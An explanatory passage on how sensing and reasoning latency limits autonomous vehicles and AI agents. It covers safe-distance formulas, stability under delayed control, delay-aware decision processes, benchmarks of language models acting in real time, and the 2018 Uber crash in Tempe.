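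The original proof is correct under its assumption that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum braking, and Intel's starting values satisfy that condition. The problem appears when engineers shorten the gap by using different braking values for different vehicles, for example when a car with good brakes follows a loaded truck.

Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded, also examine what determines the rear car's braking. Worn tires, overheated brakes, a puddle, a slope or a curve can weaken it, and two cars in the same lane may be on different surfaces. If the front car has good grip and the rear car is on ice, the safe distance at 25 m/s is more than half a kilometer, even with a response time of 0.5 s. Keeping that gap on a dry summer road would be impractical, so they propose dividing the car's operating conditions into many small regions, such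 as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving a safe distance for each. The proof holds only if the car correctly identifies the region it is in. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead calculates the braking term directly from the reported road friction and adds a margin that grows with speed and with poor visibility.

They also say the acceleration term is probably secondary when the response time is small. That is reasonable at 0.5 s, where the term adds 5.4 m to the 35 m that a car holding its speed would need in the first example. At 1.5 s, the term adds 18.4 m to 55 m, an increase of a third.

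### The largest delay a scene tolerates

The same formula can give the longest acceptable response time for a given gap. Liu and colleagues used it this way in *COLA* to set latency requirements for driving scenarios. With the values from the first example, the safe distance simplifies to

d = 25 + 30ρ + 1.5ρ²

A gap of 50 m allows a response time of 0.80 s, and a gap of 40 m allows 0.49 s. A gap of 25 m leaves no time to respond, so no computer would be fast enough.

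A car can use this result while driving to decide which computer should do its planning. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) consider a car that can send its planning to a remote computer over a wireless link, which saves energy but lengthens the response time. Suppose the response time is 0.5 s with the onboard planner and 1.0 s with the remote one, and that switching back takes 0.1 s. At a gap of 50 m, the remote planner is too slow, but the car still has time to switch, because switching and responding onboard takes 0.6 s in total, which requires only 43.5 m. Dehler and colleagues call this state "guarded". The car keeps using the remote planner but starts the onboard one at a reduced update rate and prepares it to brake as soon as it takes over. If the gap falls below 43.5 m, the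 car switches and brakes. The researchers tested the method in simulation and installed it on a real car.

Most scenes contain several road users, seen by different cameras, and few of them are about to brake. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) calculates a tolerable latency for each camera. The calculation needs the position, speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle and all nearby road users, and a future path for each. It also needs the perception software's current latency, *l₀*, and the number of frames, *K*, it takes to confirm an object.

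For each road user, the calculation starts with a latency *l* of 1 s and converts it into a reaction time:

t_r = l + K(l − l₀)

The second term is the wait for confirmation, with K = 5 in the experiments. The calculation assumes that the ego vehicle keeps its present acceleration during this time and then brakes at 4.9 m/s² or harder. The latency *l* passes if, at some later moment, the ego vehicle has used no more than 90% of the distance available and is moving at no more than 90% of the other road user's speed. Otherwise the calculation shortens *l* by 33 ms and repeats the check, down to a minimum of 33 ms. A camera's tolerable latency is the lowest value for any road user in its view. Dividing one second by that latency gives the number of frames the software must process per second.

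Suppose the ego vehicle is moving at a steady 20 m/s toward a stopped car 80 m away, and the software currently takes 33 ms per frame. Of the 72 m the vehicle may use, braking takes 40.8 m, which leaves 31.2 m, or 1.56 s, to react. Most of that time goes to confirmation, so the longest latency that passes is 0.27 s, or 3.75 frames a second. If the stopped car is 60 m away, the latency must be 0.13 s or less, which requires 7.5 frames a second, twice the rate needed at 80 m.

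Hsiao and colleagues checked the method in nine simulated scenarios with Nvidia's driving software. They ran each scenario at fixed rates from 1 to 30 frames a second to find the lowest rate without a collision, then compared that rate with the calculated one.

| Scenario | Ego speed | Lowest rate without a collision | Calculated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead changes lanes, revealing a stationary obstacle | 20 mph | 2 | 4 to 7 |
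| The same, at higher speed | 40 mph | 6 | 6.5 to 11.7 |
| Another car cuts in close ahead | 60 mph | 3 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Car 50 m ahead brakes to a stop | 70 mph | well below 1 | 2 to 8 |

The calculated frame rate varies because each scenario plays out differently at each fixed rate. It was high enough in all nine scenarios, and the three cameras studied never needed more than 36% of the frames processed at a fixed 30 frames a second. In the faster of the two lane-change scenarios, the front camera tolerated a delay of only 167 ms at some moments, while the side cameras tolerated at least 500 ms.

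These results support using the method to decide which camera needs attention first. They are weaker evidence that the calculated rate is a safe minimum, because the margin was smallest in the most demanding scenario, where one set of runs gave 6.5 against a required 6. The estimates also depend on the predicted paths. They changed when the researchers ran the calculation inside the driving software, using what the car perceived and predicted, and most of the change came from the predictions. RSS instead assumes that the car ahead could brake at any moment.

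The method does not yet account for perception errors or for objects that are hidden or not yet detected. An undetected pedestrian therefore does not affect the latency limit it calculates for the camera. If the car slowed that camera to save computing power, it would take longer to detect the pedestrian.

### When corrections arrive too late

An emergency stop is a single response, but an agent in ordinary traffic corrects its speed and position over and over. Suppose a car is following another that holds a constant speed. Let *x* be how much faster the rear car is moving, and let its acceleration depend on the value of *x* from *τ* seconds ago:

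x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ)

The gain *k* is the strength of the correction. With *k* = 2 per second, a car going 1 m/s too fast brakes at 2 m/s². Traffic researchers have long used this equation to model human drivers, as Rothery explains in *Car Following Models*, a chapter of a US government monograph on traffic flow.

The speed difference settles to zero only if kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. At that limit, it oscillates with constant amplitude, like cos(ωt). Its rate of change, −ω·sin(ωt), must equal the correction, −k·cos(ωt − ωτ). The two first match when ω = k and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, or ωτ = π/2, which gives kτ = π/2. With less delay the oscillations die out, and with more they grow, because the car is still braking for a speed difference that it has already removed.

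*On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (Wang, 2014) derives this limit with elementary mathematics. It also derives a stricter limit, kτ = 1/e (about 0.37), at which the error disappears fastest without overshooting.

Suppose a car has been moving 1 m/s too fast when its controller, with k = 2 per second, switches on. With a delay of 0.5 s, kτ is 1. The car brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second, which removes the whole difference, but its information still shows it moving too fast, so it keeps braking until it is 0.5 m/s too slow. It then overshoots the other way by 0.24 m/s, and each later swing is about half the size of the one before. With the same controller and a delay of 1 s, kτ is 2. The car slows until it is 1.5 m/s too slow, then speeds up until it is 2.1 m/s too fast, and the swings keep growing.

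With a weaker correction, the response remains stable at longer delays. The last column of the table applies to a line of cars, each following the one ahead with the same gain and delay.

| Gain *k* (per second) | Longest delay without overshoot | Longest delay for a stable pair | Longest delay for a stable line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 s | 3.14 s | 1.00 s |
| 1 | 0.37 s | 1.57 s | 0.50 s |
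| 2 | 0.18 s | 0.79 s | 0.25 s |
| 4 | 0.09 s | 0.39 s | 0.13 s |

The limit for a line of cars is stricter, at kτ = 1/2, because a car can eventually settle and still pass on a larger disturbance than it received. Rothery gives an example with nine cars 12 m apart and kτ = 0.8, which is well inside the limit for a pair. The first car slows by 8 km/h over two seconds and then returns to its original speed. The disturbance grows from car to car, and about 24 s after it began, the seventh and eighth cars collide, a collision that a test with only two cars would not have revealed.

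Weakening the correction also makes errors last longer. *The role of communication delays in the optimal control* (2025) finds that the gain which best balances control effort against error is lower with delay than without it and falls further as the delay grows.

Adaptive cruise control keeps disturbances from growing partly by keeping a gap that increases with speed. *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway* (Ma, Pagilla and Darbha, 2025) shows that if a command takes up to *τ₀* to change the car's acceleration, some choice of controller gains will prevent this growth whenever the time gap is longer than 2*τ₀*. For *τ₀* = 0.5 s, any time gap longer than 1 s is enough. If the car ahead also transmits its acceleration, the required time gap can fall to 0.67 s.

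A gap that keeps traffic smooth may be too short for an emergency stop. At 20 m/s, a time gap of 1 s is 20 m, and the fixed spacing of 5 m that Ma and colleagues add in their simulation brings it to 25 m. RSS requires 40.4 m for a response time of 0.5 s with the braking values used earlier. A car following at 25 m could pass every test of smooth following and still hit the car ahead if it braked as hard as RSS allows.

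### Limits of the simple model

The equation assumes a constant delay. For delays that vary, *Stability and oscillation of linear delay differential equations* (2020) extends an older result that, with a constant gain, guarantees stability if *k* times the longest delay is less than 3/2. This limit is only slightly stricter than π/2, but it applies to the longest delay rather than the average. On He and Shi's vehicle, a constant delay equal to the mean of 0.522 s would allow a gain of up to 3.0 per second. The slowest cycle took 1.418 s, so stability is guaranteed only for gains below about 1.06 per second. A higher gain could still be stable, but this result would not guarantee it.

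Other omissions can make the model underestimate stability. It leaves out any drag or friction that acts immediately, which helps stabilize the system. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) notes that adding such a term never makes a stable system of this kind unstable. The model also leaves out compensation for a known delay, which also helps.

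A real car's response to commands is also more complicated than the equation assumes. Its brakes have a maximum force, its tires can slip, and a sensible driver reacts more strongly when the gap is short, but the equation does not include the gap. Steering also involves sideways movement and rotation, so the π/2 limit does not carry over directly, though the same pattern appears in more detailed steering models. In a simulation from *Passivity-exploiting stabilization of semilinear single-track vehicle models with distributed tire friction dynamics* (2026), a car with a steering delay of 0.6 s became stable only after large swings, and with a delay of 1 s it was unstable.

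At higher speed, the same steering angle moves a car sideways more quickly, which has an effect similar to raising the gain. *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (2025) reports that a car with delayed steering usually has a critical speed, below which it returns to a straight path after a small disturbance. A shorter delay can raise the usable speed. Mali (2026), in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units at the Sensor*, simulated a small vehicle that follows a dark line on the floor. Ordinary software has to wait for the whole camera image, so it decides how to steer at least 17 ms after the relevant row of pixels arrives. A circuit attached to the camera decides in 0.27 ms. The vehicle could follow the line at up to 10 m/s with the circuit, compared with 4.75 m/s with the software.

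## Planning while the world keeps moving

A short formula can show how delay affects simple responses such as braking and correcting speed, but many agents choose among several actions by looking ahead. In the usual mathematical model of that choice, the world doesn't change until the agent has decided. This is especially unrealistic for language models, which may reason for seconds or minutes before each action. Researchers have added delay to the mathematical model, but the agent then has a much larger problem to solve.

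### The standard decision model

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states *S* that the world can be in, a set of actions *A*, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and a reward for each step. At each step the agent observes the state and picks an action, then the world moves to its next state. A policy is a rule for picking the action in each state, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward. "Markov" means the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, so the agent can ignore how it got there.

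Time passes in this model only when the agent acts. This assumption suits a board game, where the pieces stay put while a player thinks, but not a robot, which keeps moving while its software computes.

Suppose a robot in a corridor moves one cell left or right per step, and its position reports are three steps old. The latest report puts it in cell 5. If its last three commands were all "right", it is now in cell 8, and if they were all "left", it is in cell 2. The right action may differ between the two cases, but a policy that uses only the report can't distinguish them. As *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) explains, the process is no longer Markov, because the next observation depends on more than the current observation and the chosen action.

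### Adding past actions to the state

The standard remedy is to make the recent commands part of the state. With a fixed delay of *d* steps, the agent's state at time *t* becomes

x(t) = (s(t−d), a(t−d), …, a(t−1))

In the corridor this might be (5, right, right, right), and the agent can work out from it that it is in cell 8. If the wheels sometimes slip, the agent can calculate a probability for each cell instead.

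*Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) shows that a decision process with late observations, actions or costs can be reduced to one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space. If the delay is constant, late observations and late actions lead to the same kind of enlarged state. For late actions, *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves that a policy earns the same rewards in the original delayed process as in the enlarged process without delay.

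With |A| possible actions and a delay of d steps, remembering the past d actions multiplies the number of states by up to |A|^d. For 10 actions and 3 steps, that is a factor of 1,000. If an agent with 10 actions makes ten decisions a second and has the 0.52 s mean latency He and Shi measured in Autoware, about five actions are outstanding and the factor is 100,000. Deciding twice as often would double the number of outstanding actions and raise the factor to ten billion, even with the same delay in seconds. A neural network can take the past actions as inputs instead of using a table with an entry for every combination, but it still has to learn their effects.

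Standard learning algorithms can work on the enlarged process without changes. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) notes that the best policy for the enlarged process is also the best policy for the delayed one. An agent following that policy may still do worse than one with no delay, because it cannot tell from its past commands that someone stepped into the corridor two steps ago.

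### When the delay varies

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht derived a second reduction for random delays, where the agent also needs to know how old its information is. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) therefore adds to the state the number of steps since the last observation arrived. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020), the state includes the current observation and action delays and at least the last *K* actions, where *K* is the longest possible sum of the two delays.

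The rare slow cycle therefore determines the size of the problem. He and Shi's slowest cycle took 1.418 s, or about 15 steps at ten decisions a second, while the mean cycle took five steps. With 10 actions, the factor rises from 10⁵ for the mean cycle to 10¹⁵ for the slowest.

Random delay can also disturb the order of events. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that two commands sent at different times may take effect at the same step. The designer then has to decide which one counts. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) avoids a similar problem with observations by assuming that the agent uses them in order and that no delay exceeds a known maximum. Either assumption can fail on a real network.

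### Thinking longer or acting sooner

These models treat delay as a property of the equipment, but a language model partly controls its own delay through how long it reasons, and reasoning for longer can improve many answers.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that after *t* seconds of reasoning an agent has found a good action with probability 1 − e^(−t/2), and that the situation has not changed in the meantime with probability e^(−λt), where *λ* is the rate of change. The action then works with probability

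(1 − e^(−t/2)) · e^(−λt)

which is highest at t = 2 ln(1 + 1/(2λ)). If the situation changes once every ten seconds on average, the agent should think for 3.6 s, and it succeeds 58% of the time. If the situation changes once a second, it should think for only 0.8 s and succeeds 15% of the time. Thinking for 3.6 s in the faster case would reduce that to 2%. A fixed amount of reasoning will therefore be wrong for some situations, even if it is right on average.

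*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures this trade-off with three games, together called Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In Freeway the agent crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it prepares soup with a scripted partner. The game advances one step each time the agent generates a set number of tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction. Measuring time in tokens makes the results independent of hardware, and the token count closely tracked running time on DeepSeek's servers.

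They compared three designs on games of medium difficulty. The "planning" agent, DeepSeek-R1, reasons for as long as it needs and then carries out a series of moves. The "reactive" agent, DeepSeek-V3, gives a short answer at every step. The third design, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. Near the end of each step, its fast model reads the latest state of the game along with the slow model's unfinished reasoning, then picks a move. The table shows average scores over the three games, where 1 is the best result seen.

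| Tokens per game step | Planning | Reactive | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

When the time allowed per step falls from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens, the planning agent goes from being the better of the two single-model designs to the worse. In one game of Snake, it ran into a wall because it was following a plan for a position the snake had already left. The reactive agent always acts in time, but it falls into traps that it would need to look several moves ahead to avoid. At 8,000 tokens per step, its average score dropped from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's dropped from 0.88 to 0.50.

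Cutting the slow model's reasoning short did not make it a good fast agent. R1 averaged 0.01 with a 4,000-token limit because it usually had no usable move when the limit cut it off. AgileThinker's fast model also needed enough time to finish, about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

These games run more slowly than "real time" suggests. At DeepSeek's measured speed of 0.047 s per token, 8,000 tokens take about six minutes. The results show how the designs compare as time runs short, but not that any of them could react within a second.

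### The same games, paused and running

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses wall-clock time. Its benchmark has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, and the agent's previous command stays in effect while it decides. The benchmark records response latency, the time from observation to answer, separately from staleness, which the paper calls "action age". The two differ when an answer has to wait for the game's next step.

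They then ran the same tasks with the game paused during each response. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took 19 s per response on average. Jev, a model that only scores a list of possible actions, took 0.52 s. Game scores measure progress toward a fixed target for each game, up to 100, and the table shows their average over the six games.

| Game clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused during responses | 43.9 | 28.3 |
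| Normal speed | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times normal speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice normal speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

Anyone who chose a model for live play using a test that pauses the game during each response would have chosen the wrong one. Such a test is closed-loop, but pausing removes the effect of latency. In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol's median response took 14 s, long enough for the snake to make 21 moves.

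Even Jev can be too slow. In one recorded game, turning left was safe when Jev observed the board, but Jev took 824 ms to answer and the snake moved every 667 ms. So the snake went one cell further before turning, and the turn led it into a deadly object.

Speed alone did not determine the scores, though. The fastest of the 13 models tested took 0.25 s per response and scored 7.4, while the highest-scoring model took 0.82 s and scored 16.6. Jev did about equally well in the paused and live versions of Bird, a game of flying through gaps between pipes. Pan and colleagues suggest that the type of command explains this, because each choice in Bird sets a schedule of wing flaps that continues while the model works on the next choice. They did not test that explanation separately.

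The agents received text descriptions of each game, so these figures leave out the time and errors of processing images.

### Training agents for a running clock

Pan and colleagues also found a way to use the slow model without waiting for it. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried other moves from saved positions and wrote short instructions for Jev. One instruction for Snake was to look two turns ahead and keep an escape route. Jev tried draft instructions at normal speed, and the researchers kept a new version only if it raised the score on separate validation tasks.

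After two rounds, Jev's average on held-out tasks rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games. The teacher's practice and Jev's own practice both seem to matter. After one round, the average was 19.4 when both practiced, 14.1 when only the teacher did, and 13.1 when only Jev did, although the amount of practice also differed between versions. The same instructions doubled the score of another small model, StartLux 4B, but most of that gain came from a single game. The method also needs an environment that can be returned to a saved position, which isn't possible on a real road.

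In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by trial and error on Snake and on Frogger, a game about crossing traffic. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, the game advances after the model generates a set number of tokens, but here that number ranges from 400 down to 50.

The training differs from the usual kind in three ways. The game keeps running while the model reasons, so the model learns from the consequences of acting late. New observations enter the model's context while it reasons, so it can revise its decision before acting. The game also starts slowly, at 1,600 tokens per update, and speeds up during training.

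The table shows how often each version won a Frogger task in which the frog has to cross the road and return. None of the versions had trained on this task.

| Training method | 400 tokens per update | 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 49% | 8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Reasoning cut off at each update | 97% | 28% | 27% | 24% |
| All three changes | 95% | 92% | 88% | 69% |

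The versions failed in different ways. At 50 tokens, the model trained on a waiting game lost every time because something hit it while it was still reasoning. The model with the cutoff always moved in time, but 76% of its games ended in a bad move. With all three changes, 19% of games ended through inaction and 12% through a bad move. The model had learned to vary how long it reasoned, which a fixed cutoff does not allow. But at 400 tokens the cutoff version did slightly better, so a test at that speed alone would not have shown the difference.

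Schneider and colleagues added the changes one at a time in Snake. At 50 tokens per update, training on a running game raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. Adding observations during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and the gradual speed-up raised it to 0.85. On an unfamiliar task, the speed-up raised the score only from 0.57 to 0.60. The experiments cover one small model in two simple games, and the gradual speed-up requires control over the environment's clock.

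### Language models driving a real car

In DrivingBench, Ramabadran and colleagues had language models drive a Toyota Corolla in real time. Each model could request camera images, stop the car, or set a steering level, a speed and a duration of 5 to 60 s. While the model reasoned, the car carried out the last command, and it braked when that command ran out. The course was 127 m long, and each model had up to three attempts. A safety driver braked when the car left the course or was about to hit something.

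| Model | Median time from previous tool call to driving command | Median time between driving commands, by attempt | Share of course completed, by attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 10.0 s, 12.1 s | 49%, 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 13.5 s, 12.4 s, 14.8 s | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 28.7 s, 23.6 s, 17.7 s | 8%, 11%, 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 18.9 s, 60.8 s, 32.7 s | 9%, 10%, 45% |

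An old image is a problem mainly when the car has moved far since it was taken. In Grok's second attempt, the last command came 17 s after the last image, and the car rolled 7.4 m in that time before crossing the cones. Fable once acted on an image that was 55 s old, but the car had moved only 2.1 m in that time.

Stopping to think also made the car slower to steer. Its steering motor works only while the car is rolling, so a steering change took 4.0 s to build up from rest, compared with 1.9 s on the move. Fable's car was moving for only 15% of its second attempt. In its third, Fable ordered a gentle right turn 20 s after its last image, and the car did not have enough room to complete it.

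GPT-6 Astra succeeded by slowing down and looking more often. In its first attempt it commanded speeds of up to 1.5 m/s, and it later wrote that a strong correction had come after most of the available space was gone. In its second attempt it kept to 0.5 to 0.8 m/s and requested 33 images instead of 13. In 4.9 s, the model's median time per command, the car covers 7.4 m at 1.5 m/s and 3.9 m at 0.8 m/s. Grok also identified its timing problem and planned to send each command before the previous one ran out, but in its next attempt every command after the first still arrived too late.

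Latency does not explain the ranking. Sol was nearly as fast as Astra but never got past the first corner. Eight of the eleven attempts ended there because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on. Each model had only one series of attempts, in its own company's or vendor's software, so the table compares whole systems on a single occasion.

An interface can hide a timing assumption, as an earlier version of the controls did. The model drew a path on the image, and the software required the car to be at the start of that path when it received the path. In one run the car moved 2.4 m while the model was planning, so the software rejected a valid turn. In the final version, each command starts when the software accepts it, and each image comes with its age.

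### A slow adviser and a fast planner

Another approach leaves the driving to a fast planner and uses the slow model only for advice. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, built such a system for a delivery robot on campus sidewalks. Five times a second, the planner uses recent camera images and a goal to produce and score 64 possible paths, each covering the next 4 s. The slow model, a vision-language model, receives one camera image with the 18 highest-scoring paths drawn and numbered on it, and returns either a path number or a stop command. The robot sends a new request every second without waiting for earlier replies.

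In one test run, the median reply took 2.7 s, by which time the robot had moved and the planner had produced new paths. The software shifts the advised path to allow for the robot's movement, removes the part already traveled and measures how close each new path is to the rest. It then combines the two opinions:

p = (1 − α) · p_planner + α · p_adviser, with α = 0.75 · e^(−age/5)

Here *p* is the weight given to a path, and *age* is the age of the advice in seconds. The adviser's share falls from 75% for fresh advice to 44% after 2.7 s, and the software discards the advice after 5 s.

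On five real routes, the planner alone needed 3.49 human takeovers per 100 m. Following the advised path directly until the next reply raised this to 8.15, so old advice used this way was worse than none. The combined method needed 0.87. Much of the improvement came from choosing among fresh paths, since picking the new path closest to the old advice cut takeovers to between 1.74 and 2.18.

The evidence for reducing the weight of advice as it ages is weaker. In a simulated left turn with a 2 s delay, the robot's position error was slightly smaller without the reduction. But the simulated adviser always gave the best advice for the moment of the request, and nothing in the scene changed afterward to make that advice wrong. A closely related method still completed more than 80% of simulated routes with a 5 s delay, but the same limit applies to that finding.

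The scheme also fails if none of the planner's paths is good, because the adviser can only choose among them. The adviser chose worse paths than the planner on easy stretches of sidewalk, but better ones in difficult scenes, such as junctions and encounters with pedestrians. In those difficult scenes, using Gemini 3 Flash as the adviser reduced the average distance between the chosen path and a human operator's path from 1.64 to 1.16 m. Gemini 3 Flash took 8.1 s per reply, though, which was over the 5 s limit. The robot instead used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which took 1.7 s in the same test and was only slightly less accurate, at 1.21 m.

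The robot's low speed makes old advice easier to use. At its limit of 0.5 m/s, it moves 1.35 m during a 2.7 s delay.

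## What the agent assumes others will do

Even an agent with fully up-to-date information has to forecast what other road users will do until its maneuver ends. In the left-turn example, it has to forecast the oncoming car's motion over the next 5 s. The table shows four common ways to represent such a forecast.

| Representation | What goes in | What the planner receives | How error grows with the horizon |
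|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | Current position, speed and heading | One path | With the square of time if the other vehicle accelerates |
| Likely paths with probabilities | Past movement, often with a map and nearby road users | Several paths, each with a probability | The paths spread apart, and the true one may be missing |
| Fixed bounds | Current position and speed, with limits on speed and acceleration | Every position the other vehicle could reach | The region grows roughly with the square of time |
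| Prediction set with stated coverage | A predictor and its errors on past recordings | A path with a margin around it | The margin grows as fast as the recorded errors |

### Constant speed and heading

The simplest forecast assumes that the other vehicle will keep its current speed and heading. Its errors grow as they do in delay compensation, but over a longer time. An unforeseen acceleration of 1 m/s² gives an error of 0.5 m after 1 s, 2 m after 2 s and 8 m after 4 s. An error of 1 m/s in the measured speed grows more slowly, to 4 m after 4 s. At 15 m/s, a heading error of 5° shifts the forecast sideways by 1.3 m after 1 s and 5.2 m after 4 s, which is more than the width of a lane.

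Old information makes the forecast longer. If the data is 0.5 s old and the planner needs a position 4 s from now, the forecast has to cover 4.5 s, and the same acceleration gives an error of 10.1 m instead of 8 m. The half second adds 2.1 m of error to this forecast but only 0.6 m to a forecast for 1 s from now.

The planner gets no information about this growth. Unless the designer adds a margin, the planner gives as much weight to the position forecast 4 s ahead as to the one 1 s ahead.

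### Several likely paths

Many learned predictors output several paths, because a single path cannot show that a car might either turn or go straight. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared ten predictors, some of which use the map and the movement of nearby road users as well as the vehicle's own past movement.

Researchers usually score a predictor by its average displacement error, the mean distance between the forecast and actual positions. When the predictor forecasts several paths, often six, they count only the one closest to what happened. A predictor can therefore score well by including the right path among five wrong ones, but the planner has to act before the outcome shows which path is right.

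The probabilities can also change a decision. Suppose the oncoming car is 80 m away, and the predicted probabilities are 99.5% that it holds its speed and 0.5% that it accelerates at 1 m/s². The car would arrive after 5.33 s if it holds its speed and after 4.62 s if it accelerates. An agent that accepts up to a 1% risk of conflict goes. If the predicted probability of acceleration is 2% instead, the same agent waits. Checking which probability is more accurate would take hundreds of similar encounters.

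### The crash in Tempe

A more serious problem arises when the set doesn't include the true path. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for automated driving struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software calculated in the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact.

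The software put each object into a class, gave most classes a typical goal, and combined that goal with the object's past positions to generate possible paths. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only from observed movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions and generated a new path.

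| Time before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
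| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her walking across the road. When it kept one classification long enough to build a new history, it still predicted the wrong path because it assigned her the goal of following the lane. The sensors supplied new data throughout, so fresher data would not have solved the problem.

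At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 s that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because a false alarm could cause violent and unnecessary braking.

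The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about 1 s before impact and began steering 0.02 s before it. When the pause ended, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision. In that case, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the SUV gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The SUV was traveling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

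The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the pause's effect. When it began, the SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. If the braking had built up at only 5 m/s³, the impact speed would have been 30 to 35 mph. At 2.5 s before impact, however, the SUV was about 48 m away and could have stopped in 42 m within both limits, leaving 0.3 s for latency. At that point, the software was predicting that she would move along the next lane. The wrong forecasts therefore probably mattered more than the pause.

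The SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated how the braking system would have responded, assuming ideal sensors. The system would have begun braking 1.4 s before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, because slowing the SUV gave her time to get past. In the other three, the SUV would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

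Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. Uber then phased out the pause and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than 4 s before impact, but Uber made this estimate after it had studied the crash.

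### Bounds on what others may do

A planner can also work from limits on others' movement instead of guessing their goals, as RSS does with the car ahead. Weast (2020) argues in an Intel paper, *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, that such limits can guide a car even while an object's class keeps changing. In Tempe, a limit based on walking speed would have included the path the woman took. But the same limit applies to everyone standing near a road. If pedestrians may move at 2 m/s, anyone within 5 m of the car's path could be in it 2.5 s later.

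The range of possible positions grows quickly with time. With Intel's starting values of 3.5 m/s² for acceleration and 8 m/s² for braking, a car moving at 15 m/s could be anywhere in a 6 m stretch of road after 1 s and a 74 m stretch after 4 s. In the left-turn example, the agent would need a gap of 119 m instead of 75 m.

Assuming the most extreme movement physically possible would make these regions larger still. Weast points out that a car designed never to hit the one ahead would have to assume the other could brake like a race car, and keep its distance accordingly. The engineering body IEEE addressed this in its standard 2846 (IEEE, 2022), which asks designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

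The standard describes common situations and lists the quantities that need a limit in each. For a car ahead, the quantity is maximum braking. For a vehicle behind, the quantities include maximum acceleration, minimum braking and the longest response time. For a pedestrian crossing the road, they include speed, response time and how fast the person can change direction.

The standard leaves the choice of numbers largely to designers, and IEEE's working group published separate guidance on choosing them in 2024. Few regulations give numbers either. In early 2022, IEEE knew of only two, one of them a German rule that lets automated cars assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The standard also excludes perception and prediction errors, so designers have to allow for these separately.

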